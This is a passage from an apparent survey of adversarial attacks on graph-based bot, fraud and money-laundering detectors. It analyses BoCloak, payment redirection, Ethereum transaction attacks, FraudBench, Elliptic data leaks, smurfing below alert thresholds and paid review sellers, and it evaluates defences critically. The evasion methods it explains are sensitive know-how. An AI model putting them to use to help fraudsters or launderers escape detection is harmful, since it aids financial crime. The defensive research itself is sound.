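A more serious problem is that the editing test let BoCloak delete links, which an add-only attacker cannot do, and the algorithm counts only added links towards its budget. In one example, BoCloak removed the target bot's five links and added four new ones, so the detector had only the new links to use. The researchers' general definition of a budget would count this as nine link changes, plus the changes to the profile. If the old links had stayed, the four new ones would have had to outweigh them.

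BoCloak also has the advantage of copying a profile, while at least one older attack, FGA, could not change features. The experiment did not test BoCloak's links without the copied profile, so the profile may account for part of its lead.

The attack also depends on other bots. When BoCloak chose which accounts to copy, it gave 95.8% of the weight to templates with bots among their followers. Copying such a template requires other bots to follow the target, so the attacker must control or create those bots, and the budget does not include the effort of doing so.

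Finally, an attacker using BoCloak needs labels showing which accounts are bots and which of those bots the detector misses. Attackers can learn this about their own bots by watching which ones the platform removes, but anyone else's surviving account could be a human or an undetected bot. On TwiBot-22, BoCloak had 3,638 templates to choose from, many more than a small operator could expect to have.

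BotRGCN was a weak detector on TwiBot-22, with an F1 score of 0.58 before the attack. That weakness alone does not explain BoCloak's success, because one edit hid 99.3% of the bots on the older Cresci-2015 dataset, where BotRGCN's F1 score was 0.98.

### A harder dataset and three defences

BoCloak did worse on BotSim-24, a set of 2,907 accounts that includes simulated bots designed to behave much like humans. It hid 58.2% of the bots from BotRGCN with one edit. The older attacks hid 51% to 57% without restrictions and at most 2% with them.

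Bots in BotSim-24 have about 19 links on average, compared with fewer than four in TwiBot-22, so one new link should have less influence there. The detector also mattered, since one edit on BotSim-24 hid 88.7% of the bots from GAT and 89.2% from Simple-HGN. BotRGCN's resistance disappeared with more edits, as three hid 93.3% of the bots and five hid 99.3%.

Mukherjee and colleagues then added three standard defences to BotRGCN. One was GNNGuard, the pruning model. GRAND randomly drops nodes during training and rewards the detector for giving consistent answers. RobustGCN represents each account's state as a range of likely values and gives less weight to neighbours with uncertain states. The table shows the share of bots that each attack hid:

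| Attack | No defence | GNNGuard | GRAND | RobustGCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted Nettack, TwiBot-22, one edit | 79.8% | 41.7% | 68.7% | 84.5% |
| BoCloak, TwiBot-22, one edit | 86.7% | 84.7% | 83.7% | 85.3% |
| BoCloak, TwiBot-22, five edits | 94.0% | 90.0% | 93.7% | 88.3% |
| BoCloak, BotSim-24, one edit | 58.2% | 52.7% | 55.0% | 55.1% |
| BoCloak, BotSim-24, five edits | 99.3% | 79.2% | 92.3% | 66.2% |

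On TwiBot-22, GNNGuard nearly halved Nettack's success but barely affected BoCloak's. This fits the earlier finding that pruning stops attacks that create unlikely links but not those that imitate existing neighbourhoods. The defences also lowered BotRGCN's F1 score on TwiBot-22 from 0.58 to between 0.51 and 0.56.

They worked better on BotSim-24 with five edits, but those results are less reliable. BoCloak's reported success rate against RobustGCN was 66.2% with the restrictions and 44.0% without them, even though lifting a restriction cannot weaken the best available attack.

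None of these defences was specific to BoCloak. The researchers suggest comparing each account's neighbourhood with typical human and bot neighbourhoods, training the detector on attacks that obey the same restrictions, and relying more on behaviour that is hard to keep up for long. They did not test these ideas.

### New bots that can only add links

A second experiment was strictly add-only. The attacker created a new bot and could add links to it but delete nothing, and humans still could not follow it. The only comparison was with a new bot that had random links. The table shows how often BotRGCN classified the new bot as human:

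| Links allowed | TwiBot-22: random | TwiBot-22: BoCloak | BotSim-24: random | BotSim-24: BoCloak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.3% | 98.1% | 10.0% | 14.5% |
| Up to 3 | 25.3% | 98.0% | 4.0% | 32.0% |
| Up to 5 | 36.7% | 97.2% | 3.3% | 47.5% |
| 20 | 96.7% | 97.2% | 22.0% | 67.5% |

On TwiBot-22, one link was enough for BoCloak. With 20 links, planning them worked almost no better than choosing them at random. About 86% of the accounts there are human, so a bot with random links gets mostly human neighbours, which may dilute the evidence against it. Random links worked much worse on BotSim-24, where 66% of accounts are human.

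The three defences had little effect here. With up to five links, BoCloak's success rate stayed above 97% on TwiBot-22 and between 41% and 46% on BotSim-24.

Mukherjee and colleagues compared BoCloak only with random links because, they said, nobody had designed an injection attack for social graphs. However, *My Brother Helps Me* had described one in 2023. That attack would have been a more demanding comparison, although it would have needed adapting because it is designed to protect an existing bot.

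The results also apply only to a fraudster who can start again with a new account. A new bot has no old links to outweigh, and its creator can choose its profile. The paper includes no test in which the attacker can add links to a bot that the detector has already caught but must keep its old ones.

### Launderers who can redirect payments but not add them

Heijmans and colleagues tested almost the opposite restriction. Their launderers can change who receives their illicit payments but cannot add payments or accounts.

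The payments came from two synthetic datasets created by IBM, with about 5.1 million and 6.9 million transactions. Illicit payments made up 0.10% of one and 0.05% of the other. The detector, a GNN that sums the messages from separate payments, classified each payment as licit or illicit. The researchers defined a criminal account as one that sends or receives at least one illicit payment at any time in the data. The white-box attacker could redirect an illicit payment only to another criminal account, and could not change its sender, amount or time.

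A payment has one recipient, so an attack cannot change the recipient in small steps. Heijmans and colleagues get around this by temporarily treating the recipient as a mixture of accounts. If $p_j$ is the probability of redirecting payment $j$, and $Q_{ji}$ is the probability that account $i$ would then receive it, the weight of account $i$ in the mixture is

$$\hat B_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1 - p_j & \text{if } i \text{ is the current recipient,} \\ p_j Q_{ji} & \text{if } i \text{ is another permitted recipient.} \end{cases}$$

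With $p_j = 0.4$ and two equally likely alternatives, the current recipient has a weight of 0.6 and each alternative has 0.2. The detector's output now changes smoothly with $p$ and $Q$, so the attack can adjust them step by step to increase the detector's errors. It then draws 50 complete sets of real redirections from these probabilities and keeps the set that lowers PR-AUC the most.

When the attacker redirected 5% of the illicit payments or fewer, PR-AUC fell by less than 5% of its original value. When the attacker redirected 50%, it fell by up to a fifth. Random redirections among the same accounts lowered it much less. To cause the larger drops, launderers would have to change a large part of their operation, since half of the illicit payments in the first dataset's test period is about 800.

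The effect varied with the detector. Heijmans and colleagues also attacked a GNN that combines several aggregation rules. Redirecting half of the illicit payments lowered its PR-AUC by about 3% on the first dataset and 24% on the second.

The threat model still favours the attacker by treating all the criminal accounts as if one attacker controlled them. In the first dataset, 6,357 of these accounts could receive redirected payments. Separate gangs would have fewer accounts to choose from and might not trust one another with the money. The results do not show how many illicit payments would fail to trigger a bank's alarm.

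The experiment does not show how much better a launderer would do if they could also add payments. Heijmans and colleagues leave adding new accounts and payments to future work.

### Redirecting anybody's payments

In an appendix, Heijmans and colleagues removed the restriction and let the attacker redirect any payment, licit or illicit, to any account. They also used two larger datasets with over 31 million transactions each. When the attacker redirected 10% of all payments, PR-AUC fell by 39% to 70%.

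This loss is much larger than under the restriction, but the budgets were very different. In the first dataset, 10% of the payments in the test period is about 86,000, more than 50 times the total number of illicit payments. Random redirections lowered PR-AUC by between 19% and 64%, so much of the damage came from disrupting the graph so heavily. The researchers warn that the two sets of percentages are not directly comparable. To isolate the effect of the restriction, they would have had to give both attackers the same number of redirections.

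### Keeping payment loops unchanged

The penalty that Heijmans and colleagues use to preserve the number of short payment loops, which a bank could monitor, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cycle}} = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{c=2}^{3}\left(\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(\phi(A)^c) - \mathrm{Tr}(\phi(A')^c)}{c}\right)^2.$$

The matrices $A$ and $A'$ record the number of payments between each pair of accounts before and after the attack, and $n$ is the number of accounts. The function $\phi$ counts repeated payments between two accounts roughly as one. Raising a matrix to the power $c$ counts routes of $c$ payments, and the trace, $\mathrm{Tr}$, keeps only those that end where they started. This counts each loop once from every account in it, so the total is divided by $c$.

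They tested the penalty on artificial graphs with 8,192 accounts and about 49,000 payments, where the detector had to recognise 11 patterns, including loops and accounts that pay many others. Redirecting 10% of the payments lowered the average PR-AUC from 99% to 79.5%. With a small weight on the penalty, the attack changed far fewer loops and still lowered PR-AUC to 80.4%. Larger weights weakened the attack without preserving many more loops.

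The attacker therefore lost very little by escaping this monitor, although a bank could monitor other features of the graph. The attack had almost no effect on patterns based on the number of payments an account sends, because changing a payment's recipient doesn't change that number. Heijmans and colleagues did not use the penalty in their laundering tests, so how much an attacker would lose by preserving loops there is unknown.

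### Training against permitted changes

Adversarial training worked well against redirected payments. Heijmans and colleagues trained the laundering detector on attacks that redirected 20% of the illicit payments. An attacker who knew the new detector's parameters and redirected 50% lowered its PR-AUC only about as much as random redirections had lowered the original detector's. Without an attack, the defence changed PR-AUC by at most 1.3 percentage points.

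On the artificial graphs, adversarial training raised PR-AUC under a 10% attack from about 80% to 88%. Training against attacks that redirected only 0.5% of payments gave most of this benefit.

Training against unrestricted attacks lowered PR-AUC more when there was no attack, by 2.0 to 6.5 percentage points. On two of the four datasets, the defended detector did worse than the original unless the attacker redirected more than 2% of all payments. A bank may therefore do better to train against changes that launderers can make, although the difference in budgets makes this comparison uncertain too. Training against redirections may also leave the detector vulnerable to added payments, which these experiments did not include.

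The table compares results with and without the restrictions. For bots, the figures are the share of previously caught bots that the attack hid from BotRGCN. For laundering, they are the relative loss of PR-AUC, with the number of redirected payments in brackets:

| Restriction | Attack | Without the restriction | With the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new follows from humans; TwiBot-22, one edit | Nettack | 79.8% | 9.3% |
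| No new follows from humans; TwiBot-22, one edit | FGA | 71.9% | 4.0% |
| No new follows from humans; TwiBot-22, one edit | PR-BCD | 75.8% | 8.7% |
| No new follows from humans; TwiBot-22, one edit | GOttack | 84.3% | 6.9% |
| No new follows from humans; TwiBot-22, one edit | BoCloak | 86.7% | 86.7% |
| No new follows from humans; TwiBot-22, five edits | GOttack | 99.6% | 10.6% |
| No new follows from humans; TwiBot-22, five edits | BoCloak | 94.0% | 94.0% |
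| No new follows from humans; BotSim-24, one edit | Nettack | 56.6% | 0% |
| No new follows from humans; BotSim-24, one edit | BoCloak | 58.2% | 58.2% |
| Only illicit payments, and only to criminal accounts | PR-BCD, adapted to payments | 39–70% (10% of all payments) | Up to 20% (50% of illicit payments) |

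## Experiments in which every feature change must be a real transaction

In many of the experimental attacks described so far, the attacker chooses a new node's features directly. A fraudster on a payment network instead has to make payments, pay the fees and accept whatever features result.

### One transfer and its side effects

Suppose an address on Ethereum, a public blockchain whose currency is ether, has sent four transfers averaging 5 ether to two other addresses and has 3 ether left. Its owner sends 1 ether to a new address and pays a fee of 0.001 ether:

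| Feature | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Transfers sent | 4 | 5 |
| Mean amount | 5 | 4.2 |
| Balance | 3 | 1.999 |
| Number of partners | 2 | 3 |

Even if the owner wants only to lower the mean, any transfer also changes the recipient's features and adds a link between the two addresses to the graph.

Side effects like these can make evasion impossible. Suppose the fraud score is 0.2 times the mean plus 0.1 times the number of transfers, with an alarm at 1 or above. The address starts at 1.4. An experimenter who edits only the mean, to 2.5, gets a score of 0.9 and counts this as a successful evasion. The owner can halve the mean by sending four transfers of almost nothing, but this doubles the number of transfers, so the score only falls to 1.3. The lowest score the owner can reach is about 1.27, with two tiny transfers, so no series of outgoing transfers evades this detector.

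In the notation used earlier for monotone detectors, $R$ is the set of existing records, $A$ the set of added records, $\phi$ the calculation that turns records into features, and $f$ the fraud score. The experimenter looks for a change $\delta$ that makes $f(\phi(R) + \delta)$ low. The owner has a different problem:

$$\min_{A}\; f(\phi(R \cup A)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad A \in \mathcal{T},\;\; \text{cost}(A) \le B,$$

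where $\mathcal{T}$ contains the sets of transactions that the owner can make and $B$ is the money available. The experimenter's edit is possible in practice only if some affordable $A$ gives $\phi(R \cup A) = \phi(R) + \delta$. Finding it means running $\phi$ backwards.

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, give a general account of this problem, with Android malware as their main example. They separate the change an attacker wants from its side effects, and set four conditions for a realistic attack. The attacker must be able to make the change, and the altered object must still do its job, look plausible, and evade detection after the defender has cleaned the data. For a fraudster, the second condition means ending up with the stolen money. The fourth would matter in the example if the defender ignored transfers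 of almost nothing, because the owner's tiny transfers would then not affect the mean.

### Rules that link features

A simpler way to exclude impossible features is to write down the relations between them and limit the search to values that satisfy those relations. In the example, the number of transfers times the mean must equal the total sent. The experimenter's edit breaks this rule, because 4 × 2.5 is 10 and the total is still 20.

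Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation*, write such rules as $g(x) \le b$ and look for the smallest change that obeys them and makes the model wrong:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\|\delta\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad g(x + \delta) \le b,\;\; y \cdot f(x + \delta) < 0.$$

Here the label $y$ is +1 or −1, and the model is right when $f$ has the same sign as $y$. Computers solve problems with many conditions more easily if the conditions become penalties. For a single record, the method works with

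$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\|\delta\|_2^2 + \sum_j \Big(\lambda_j \zeta_j + \tfrac{1}{2}\rho_j \zeta_j^2\Big) + \mu\,\xi + \tfrac{1}{2}\varrho\,\xi^2.$$

Roughly, $\zeta_j$ measures how badly the change breaks rule $j$, and $\xi$ measures how far the model is from making a mistake. The search alternates between adjusting $\delta$ to reduce $\mathcal{L}$ and increasing the weights $\lambda_j$ and $\mu$ for conditions that $\delta$ does not yet meet. The squared terms steer the search towards permitted values even when the initial weights are badly wrong, and the user can give important rules a larger $\rho_j$.

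The method can also find a universal change, a single $\delta$ that works on many records at once. Nishad and colleagues tested it on data about loans, network traffic, medical diagnosis and industrial control systems, and counted an attack as successful only if the altered record obeyed every rule. The universal version succeeded more often than the best earlier method on every dataset, by 2.9 to 47.9 percentage points, and ran at least 45 times faster.

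But a record can obey every rule and still be one the fraudster cannot produce. Four transfers with a mean of 2.5 ether and a total of 10 are consistent, but an owner who has already sent 20 ether from the address cannot lower the total to 10. To represent an add-only attacker, the rules would also have to compare new values with old ones, for instance by forbidding the total to fall. The method also treats features as continuous, so it could produce a fractional number of transfers. Nishad and colleagues describe a way to learn rules from data, which could help an outsider who does not know a bank's formulas. But rules learned from existing records describe what customers have done, which may differ from what a fraudster can do.

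### Filtering out impossible records too late

Researchers can enforce rules during the search or discard impossible records at the end, and the two approaches can give very different results. Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, compared them by running a white-box attack on a neural network under several sets of conditions. In the strictest version, the attack repaired the record after every step and could change only fields that a real attacker controls. The table shows how many records changed class and were still valid, averaged over three runs:

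| Dataset | Rules ignored, invalid records discarded at the end | Repaired at every step | Repaired, and only fields the attacker controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club (loan default) | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| IEEE-CIS (online payments) | 0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Sparkov (simulated card payments) | 0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

On the loan data, the main rule is the formula that sets the monthly instalment from the loan's amount, interest rate and length. The repair step recalculates the instalment each time the attack changes one of these. A lender who only discarded impossible records at the end would find fewer than four successful attacks among about 26,800 test loans. The lender might conclude that the model was safe, but the number is low because the attack was searching among records that could not exist.

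Limiting the attacker to certain fields raised the number of valid attacks on the loan data because a larger share of the altered records were valid. About 2,830 loans changed class with or without the limit, but without it, more than a quarter of the altered loans broke some other rule.

The same limit removed nearly all the successful attacks on online payments. Zeng and colleagues attribute the difference to whether an attacker can change the fields that predict fraud. Loan applicants fill in many of these fields themselves, while the payment model relies largely on information that the platform produces. Defenders therefore benefit from using evidence that attackers cannot control, as the Milan researchers did with the recipients and devices of stolen transfers.

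Adversarial training was the best defence for the neural network on these three datasets. Under the strictest version of the attack, the training raised PR-AUC from 0.105 to 0.316 on loans and from 0.412 to 0.453 on online payments. The undefended model scored 0.308 on loans without any attack, so the training reversed the whole drop the attack had caused there. Clipping unusually high or low values to a normal range did not help.

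The counts include honest records that the attack pushed into the fraud class, so they do not measure how many frauds went undetected. The attack could also move each number by at most a tenth of a standard deviation, which was too little to change a category. An entry of 1 for "Visa" could fall only to 0.9, and the repair step then restored it to 1. A thief with several stolen cards could easily switch card type. Finally, the attack altered fields without altering the payments behind them. When an amount changed, it recalculated the instalment but not the averages or counts.

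### Choosing real transactions on Ethereum

In *The Feature-Space Illusion*, Frankart, Simonetto and colleagues (2026) model an attacker who has to create valid Ethereum transactions, pay for them and accept whatever features the detector's fixed calculation produces from them. They tested seven GNN designs on a new dataset, ETHFRAUD-30K, which contains 633,244 real transactions among 30,231 addresses.

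The attack uses the detector's gradient, which shows how the score would respond to a small change in each feature. An attacker cannot send a gradient to a blockchain but can use it to compare possible transactions. To a first approximation, adding transaction $t$ changes the score by

$$\Delta f \approx \nabla f \cdot \big(\phi(R \cup \{t\}) - \phi(R)\big).$$

In the earlier example, the gradient is 0.2 for the mean and 0.1 for the number of transfers. Sending 1 ether lowers the mean by 0.8 and adds one transfer, so the score changes by −0.16 + 0.10 = −0.06. Sending 2.5 ether lowers the mean by only 0.5, and the two effects cancel out. The attacker would therefore choose the smaller transfer. With a GNN, the calculation must also include the new link, and the gradient changes after every addition.

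One exposed account can lead investigators to the rest of a fraud ring. Frankart and colleagues therefore weight each account in the ring by its fraud probability, so that the attack concentrates on the accounts most likely to expose the others. Suppose the detector gives a ring's three accounts fraud probabilities of 0.95, 0.60 and 0.30. An attack that treated them equally might use transactions on the third account, which is already safe. If the weights were proportional to the probabilities, the first account would get just over half of the weight and the third about a sixth. MonTi's training loss has a similar effect.

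GATv2, a GNN that uses attention, was the weakest design against the attack, which succeeded 78.4% of the time using two or three transactions. Their cost was negligible compared with the proceeds of the fraud. GraphSAGE, which aggregates a sample of each node's neighbours, resisted 85.2% of attacks and detected fraud well, with an F1 score of 0.905. No other design did better on one of these measures without doing worse on the other.

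This is the most direct evidence so far that an add-only attacker can evade a graph-based detector with only a few transactions, because every feature change came from a transaction that somebody could send. Two or three additions are few compared with the dataset's average of about 21 transactions per address, but a few busy addresses often raise such an average, and the additions could be a large share of a new fraud account's history.

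Frankart and colleagues suggest that sampling makes a detector's decisions more stable than attention does. Other experiments only partly support this. GraphSAGE resisted Yang and colleagues' bots on large Twitter graphs but not on a smaller one, and attention often helped detectors against the fake shares added by Zhu, Pan and colleagues. GraphSAGE also keeps a node's own features separate from those of its neighbours, which Zhu, Jin and colleagues had recommended on theoretical grounds. This separation could explain its resistance just as well as sampling could.

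Adversarial training produced improvements of up to 53.6% in designs that learn how to combine neighbours, but it made sampling-based designs less robust. A platform that chose GraphSAGE, a sampling-based design, for its good results would therefore have no reason to add adversarial training without testing it first.

Attacks planned against one design often failed against another. A fraudster who does not know the detector's design would have to plan against a surrogate, so the 78.4% success rate may overstate what such a fraudster could achieve. Because attacks often fail to transfer between designs, Frankart and colleagues regard combining different detectors as a promising defence. However, combining models does not guarantee protection. When Zeng and colleagues attacked an ensemble that averaged the fraud probabilities of three different models, its PR-AUC on the online payments fell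 to 0.03.

### Editing transactions already on the blockchain

Two other studies of Ethereum fraud skip the step of turning transactions into features. *Simple Perturbations Subvert Ethereum Phishing Transactions Detection* (2024) alters one field at a time in recorded transactions and measures the effect on three classifiers: a random forest, a single decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a transaction the most common label among the transactions most similar to it. The main dataset has 23,472 transactions, of which 32% are phishing, a fraud in which the criminal tricks people into sending money or revealing their login details.

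Moving every transaction a day later lowered the random forest's accuracy from 98.8% to 95% and the nearest-neighbour classifier's from 94.5% to 83.4%. Replacing senders with other addresses from the dataset lowered the random forest's accuracy to 87%, and replacing recipients lowered it to 84%. Raising every amount by a fixed percentage lowered the random forest's accuracy to 69%, and it flagged only 119 transactions as phishing. A classifier that labelled every transaction legitimate would be 68% accurate. The same change had no effect on the nearest-neighbour classifier, and changing the amounts by random percentages had almost no effect on any of the three classifiers.

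These numbers measure how much each classifier depends on each field. Delaying a payment by a day does not change whether it is phishing, so the drop in accuracy suggests that the classifiers had partly memorised when the phishing in this dataset took place. The tests may understate this problem, because the results cover all 23,472 transactions, including any used to train the classifiers.

The numbers don't measure how often a fraudster would escape. Nobody can change the time, amount or parties of a confirmed transaction, and a phisher doesn't fully control new ones, because the victim sends the payment and decides when. Changing the recipient is the edit closest to a real attack, as a phisher can open a new address for each victim at almost no cost. But the study used addresses already in the data, which have their own histories and belong to other people. It also altered legitimate transactions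 along with fraudulent ones, so the drop in accuracy includes both missed fraud and false alarms.

*Evaluating the Vulnerability of ML-Based Ethereum Phishing Detectors to Single-Feature Adversarial Perturbations* (Alghuried, Alkinoon and colleagues, 2025) uses the same datasets, classifiers and types of change as the 2024 study, so it extends that study but does not independently confirm it. It reports that adversarial training and better feature selection reduce the damage. If the classifiers have memorised dates and addresses, better feature selection would be useful even without an attack.

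### Attacks limited by price and profit

A limit on how far features can move, like the tenth of a standard deviation in *FraudBench*, says little about what an attack would cost. Zeng and colleagues accept this and recommend budgets based on money and profit. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023) had already proposed such budgets in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*. One of their attackers has a fixed amount to spend, and the other will spend whatever still leaves a profit. If $G$ is the gain from a successful fraud, $C(A)$ the cost of the attack and $m$ the smallest profit worth having, the two limits are

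$$C(A) \le B \qquad \text{and} \qquad G - C(A) \ge m.$$

Suppose that hiding a fraud at a bank takes four helper accounts, each costing £200. A fraudster with £900 at stake would keep only £100 and might not bother, while one with £9,000 at stake would keep £8,200. A fixed budget of £500 would rule out both attacks, even though the second is clearly worthwhile for the fraudster. Under the profit limit, the bank can see that it needs the most protection against its largest frauds, because those fraudsters can afford the most additions.

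In the first example, sending 1 ether to a stranger costs the owner 1.001 ether, but sending it to another of the owner's addresses costs only the 0.001 ether fee.

Fees therefore do little to prevent evasion on a blockchain. Suppose a fraudster has 10 ether of proceeds, loses all of it if the detector flags the account, and pays 0.003 ether in fees for three extra transactions. At the success rates Frankart and colleagues found, the fraudster would keep an average of about 7.8 ether against GATv2 and about 1.5 against GraphSAGE. The platform's choice of detector changes the expected proceeds by more than 6 ether, while the fees reduce them by only 0.003. Doubling or tripling the fees would still have little effect, although charging for each new account might have more.

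### When a random forest beats the graph

Attacks on GNNs matter most if GNNs are the best detectors available. Much of the evidence that GNNs are the best comes from the Elliptic dataset. Weber, Weidele and colleagues released it with the blockchain analysis company Elliptic in *Anti-Money Laundering in Bitcoin* (2019). The dataset is a graph whose nodes are 203,769 Bitcoin transactions from 49 periods of about two weeks each, and whose links show money flowing from one transaction to the next. Elliptic labelled 4,545 transactions as illicit and 42,019 as licit, and left the rest unlabelled.

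Maganti (2026), in *When Graph Structure Becomes a Liability*, trained detectors on the first 34 periods and tested them on the last 15, using ten random seeds. A random forest that did not use the links beat every GNN. The table compares F1 scores for illicit transactions with those from the original paper:

| Study | Detector | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Weber and colleagues | Random forest, all features | 0.788 |
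| Weber and colleagues | Random forest, without summaries of neighbours | 0.694 |
| Weber and colleagues | GCN | 0.628 |
| Weber and colleagues | GCN that also receives the original features at its last layer | 0.705 |
| Maganti | Random forest, all features | 0.821 |
| Maganti | GraphSAGE, the best GNN | 0.689 |
| Maganti | Neural network that ignores links | 0.549 |

Maganti presents this as a reversal of earlier findings and quotes an F1 of 0.64 for the 2019 random forest. But the original paper gives 0.788, so the random forest was already ahead there.

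The random forest also relies partly on the graph, because 72 of the dataset's 166 features summarise the transactions directly before and after a given transaction, for example by their highest and lowest fees. Leaving these out lowered the 2019 random forest's F1 from 0.788 to 0.694. Information about neighbours was therefore useful, but a GNN was not the best way to extract it. A fraudster could still affect this random forest by adding transactions that change the summaries.

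Maganti also tested giving a GNN access to the test period's links during training. GraphSAGE's F1 was then 0.294, compared with 0.689 when it trained on earlier periods alone. This is surprising, because leaked information usually makes a detector look better than it is. The share of fraud also falls from 11.6% in the training periods to 0.3% late in the test, when the detectors almost stop working. An average over all the test periods hides this.

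In another experiment, GraphSAGE did better with randomly shuffled links (0.380) or no links (0.316) than with the real ones (0.290). Maganti concludes that the real links do harm, because fraudulent transactions mostly have licit neighbours and the GNN makes them look like those neighbours. If so, ordinary fraud already dilutes the evidence as an add-only attacker would. But 0.290 is close to the result for the badly trained GraphSAGE and far below 0.689, so the experiment may show only that the real links harm a model that already works poorly.

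The dataset also gives graphs little chance to be useful, because all the transactions in a period took place within three hours of one another and no links join different periods. If a launderer moved money the next day, this graph would not show the connection, although a bank or blockchain analyst could trace the money.

The random forest's lead is uncertain too. Liang, Trimborn and van Giersbergen (2026) point out in *Revisiting Elliptic++ for Bitcoin Forensics* that Maganti's test still used Elliptic's original features. An audit they cite, by Šafář and colleagues, found that many of these features summarise the addresses involved and include activity from the test period. A random forest could use them to recognise addresses it had already seen. Liang and colleagues measured the effect of such leaks in Elliptic++, an extension of the dataset that labels addresses instead of transactions.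 When they calculated each address's features only from information available at the time and tested the random forest on later addresses, its F1 fell from 0.846 to 0.291, which was no better than logistic regression.

Given these results, researchers who test an attack on a GNN should also test the same added transactions against a random forest, because a platform could switch to the random forest if it outperforms the GNN. Comparing the GNN with a version that has shuffled links is also useful. If shuffling does not lower accuracy, the GNN was learning little from the real links, and its failure under attack is weak evidence about graph-based detection in general.

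Experiments must also account for timing, because an added transaction can change only the features that a detector calculates afterwards. A feature that covers an address's whole lifetime mixes activity from before and after the decision. Elliptic published its features as unnamed numbers, and Elliptic++ described its 55 address features in words without exact formulas, so researchers could not work out how a new transaction would change them. Liang and colleagues have now recovered those 55 formulas from the public Bitcoin ledger and released the code. Researchers can use it to add a transaction to an address's history and recalculate the features as they would have stood on the day of the decision.

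## What fraudsters are seen to do against working detectors

In these experiments, researchers chose what the attackers knew and how much data they could add. Real fraudsters have less information when they face working detectors, and they leave only partial records of what they tried. The oldest recorded method, and one of the simplest, is to replace one large payment with several small ones.

### Payments just below a bank's threshold

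A 1970 US law required banks to report cash transactions above $10,000. By the mid-1980s criminals were splitting their deposits to stay below that amount, a practice known as smurfing or structuring, and Congress outlawed it in 1986. Banks now also set their own alert thresholds and keep them secret. But bank employees have helped launderers before, so a threshold could leak.

Jensen, Ferwerda and Wewer (2025), in *Searching for Smurfs*, looked for signs that its alert threshold had leaked at Spar Nord, a Danish bank with about 440,000 clients. A launderer who knows the threshold has a reason to pay amounts just under it, because smaller amounts would mean managing more payments. A leak should therefore produce too many payments just below the threshold and too few just above it.

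To measure this, the researchers drew a histogram of payment amounts on a logarithmic scale, with a boundary between bars at the threshold. They fitted a smooth curve to the bars further away and used it to predict the bars nearby. Their estimate of manipulation is

$$\zeta = \sum_{i\ \text{below}} (n_i - \hat n_i) + \sum_{i\ \text{above}} (\hat n_i - n_i),$$

where $n_i$ is the share of payments in bar $i$ and $\hat n_i$ is the share that the curve predicts. If the curve predicts 4.0% of payments just below the threshold and 3.0% just above it, and the bank sees 4.6% and 2.5%, then $\zeta$ is 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1%. The researchers recalculated $\zeta$ on 10,000 random resamples of the data and counted smurfing as detected only if the lower 5% confidence limit was above zero.

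They applied the test to two types of payment from 2019, which they do not identify. The table gives $\zeta$ with its lower limit in brackets:

| Bars included above the threshold | Type A (about 50,000 payments) | Type B (about 250,000 payments) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.97% (−1.25%) | 0.12% (−0.01%) |
| 2 | −3.22% (−3.61%) | −0.27% (−0.45%) |
| 3 | Not tested | −0.46% (−0.83%) |

Jensen and colleagues found no evidence of smurfing, because no lower limit is above zero, although one comes close. In simulations, the test detected smurfing under every setting when launderers split 0.5% of all payments. When they split 0.1%, it detected smurfing in none of the type A settings and two of the three type B settings.

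The test may be less sensitive on real payments than on simulated ones. In the simulation, splitting 0.5% of type A payments raised the two-bar estimate by about 1.5 percentage points. The estimate for real payments was −3.22%, a departure from the smooth curve about twice as large and in the opposite direction, which could hide some smurfing.

After the bank dropped the type A threshold, the researchers ran a second test. They compared the amounts paid in the threshold's last month with those paid in the same period a year later and found no significant difference (p = 0.26). If volumes were similar to those in 2019, each month had about 4,000 payments, and a test of that size would usually miss a change of less than about three percentage points. Launderers who knew the old threshold also might not have known that the bank had dropped it.

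Even a perfect null result would show only that launderers weren't aiming at the threshold. They could still be splitting payments into much smaller amounts, which the test would miss. It would mean, however, that secrecy about the threshold was forcing them to make more payments. Someone who knows that the threshold is £8,000 can move £79,000 in ten payments of £7,900, while someone who doesn't know it and keeps to £2,000 payments to be safe needs 40.

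Launderers can also divide money among people known as smurfs. *Smurf-Based Anti-Money Laundering in Time-Evolving Transaction Networks* (2021) searched six months of real bank data, covering more than 180 million transactions and 31 million accounts, for smurf-like patterns. Smurfs pass money on quickly, so the researchers could find the patterns with an ordinary database query instead of a much slower graph search. They sorted the suspicious patterns into categories, which suggest that launderers exploit geography. But honest businesses may also pass money quickly through several accounts, so the number of patterns doesn't show how many launderers there are.

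People who move money for launderers are sometimes called money mules, and some do not know they are laundering it. A mule who uses an everyday account gives the launderer a genuine payment history, which would otherwise take time to create. Sellers of fake reviews use real people's accounts in much the same way.

### How paid reviewers build and use accounts

App developers hire such sellers to move their apps up in search results. For *The Art and Craft of Fraudulent App Promotion in Google Play*, Rahman, Hernandez and colleagues (2019) interviewed 18 of these sellers in 2018. Each claimed to control at least 100 accounts and to have at least a year's experience. The researchers also examined 1,164 accounts that 39 other sellers said they controlled, which had posted 21,767 reviews.

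The workers described several ways to make accounts look ordinary. Two said that they let new accounts age for a month or two before using them. Others bought accounts, and one claimed to have bought 47,000. Nine organised or belonged to groups of "organic" reviewers, who post fake reviews from their personal accounts. The table compares some of the claims with the records of the other group:

| Behaviour | The 18 workers interviewed | The accounts of 39 other workers |
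|---|---|---|
| Timing | Most advised developers to spread reviews over time | Some spaced their reviews through the day, others posted in bursts |
| Choice of accounts | Six used accounts or devices in a fixed order, eight chose at random | 25 workers used at least half of their accounts on the same sets of apps |
| Length of reviews | 11 said that they wrote more than ten words | 63% of reviews had ten words or fewer |
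| Ratings | Mostly four or five stars | 95.5% had four or five stars |

Workers rarely added harmless records to outweigh the incriminating ones, although this tactic matters most in the laboratory. Of those who posted from fake accounts in their own offices, only one said he also reviewed apps nobody had paid him to review, and eight workers said they did not. The harmless reviews came mainly from organic reviewers, who review apps they use in everyday life. One organiser said of them, "The real users' behaviors serve the purpose of authenticity."

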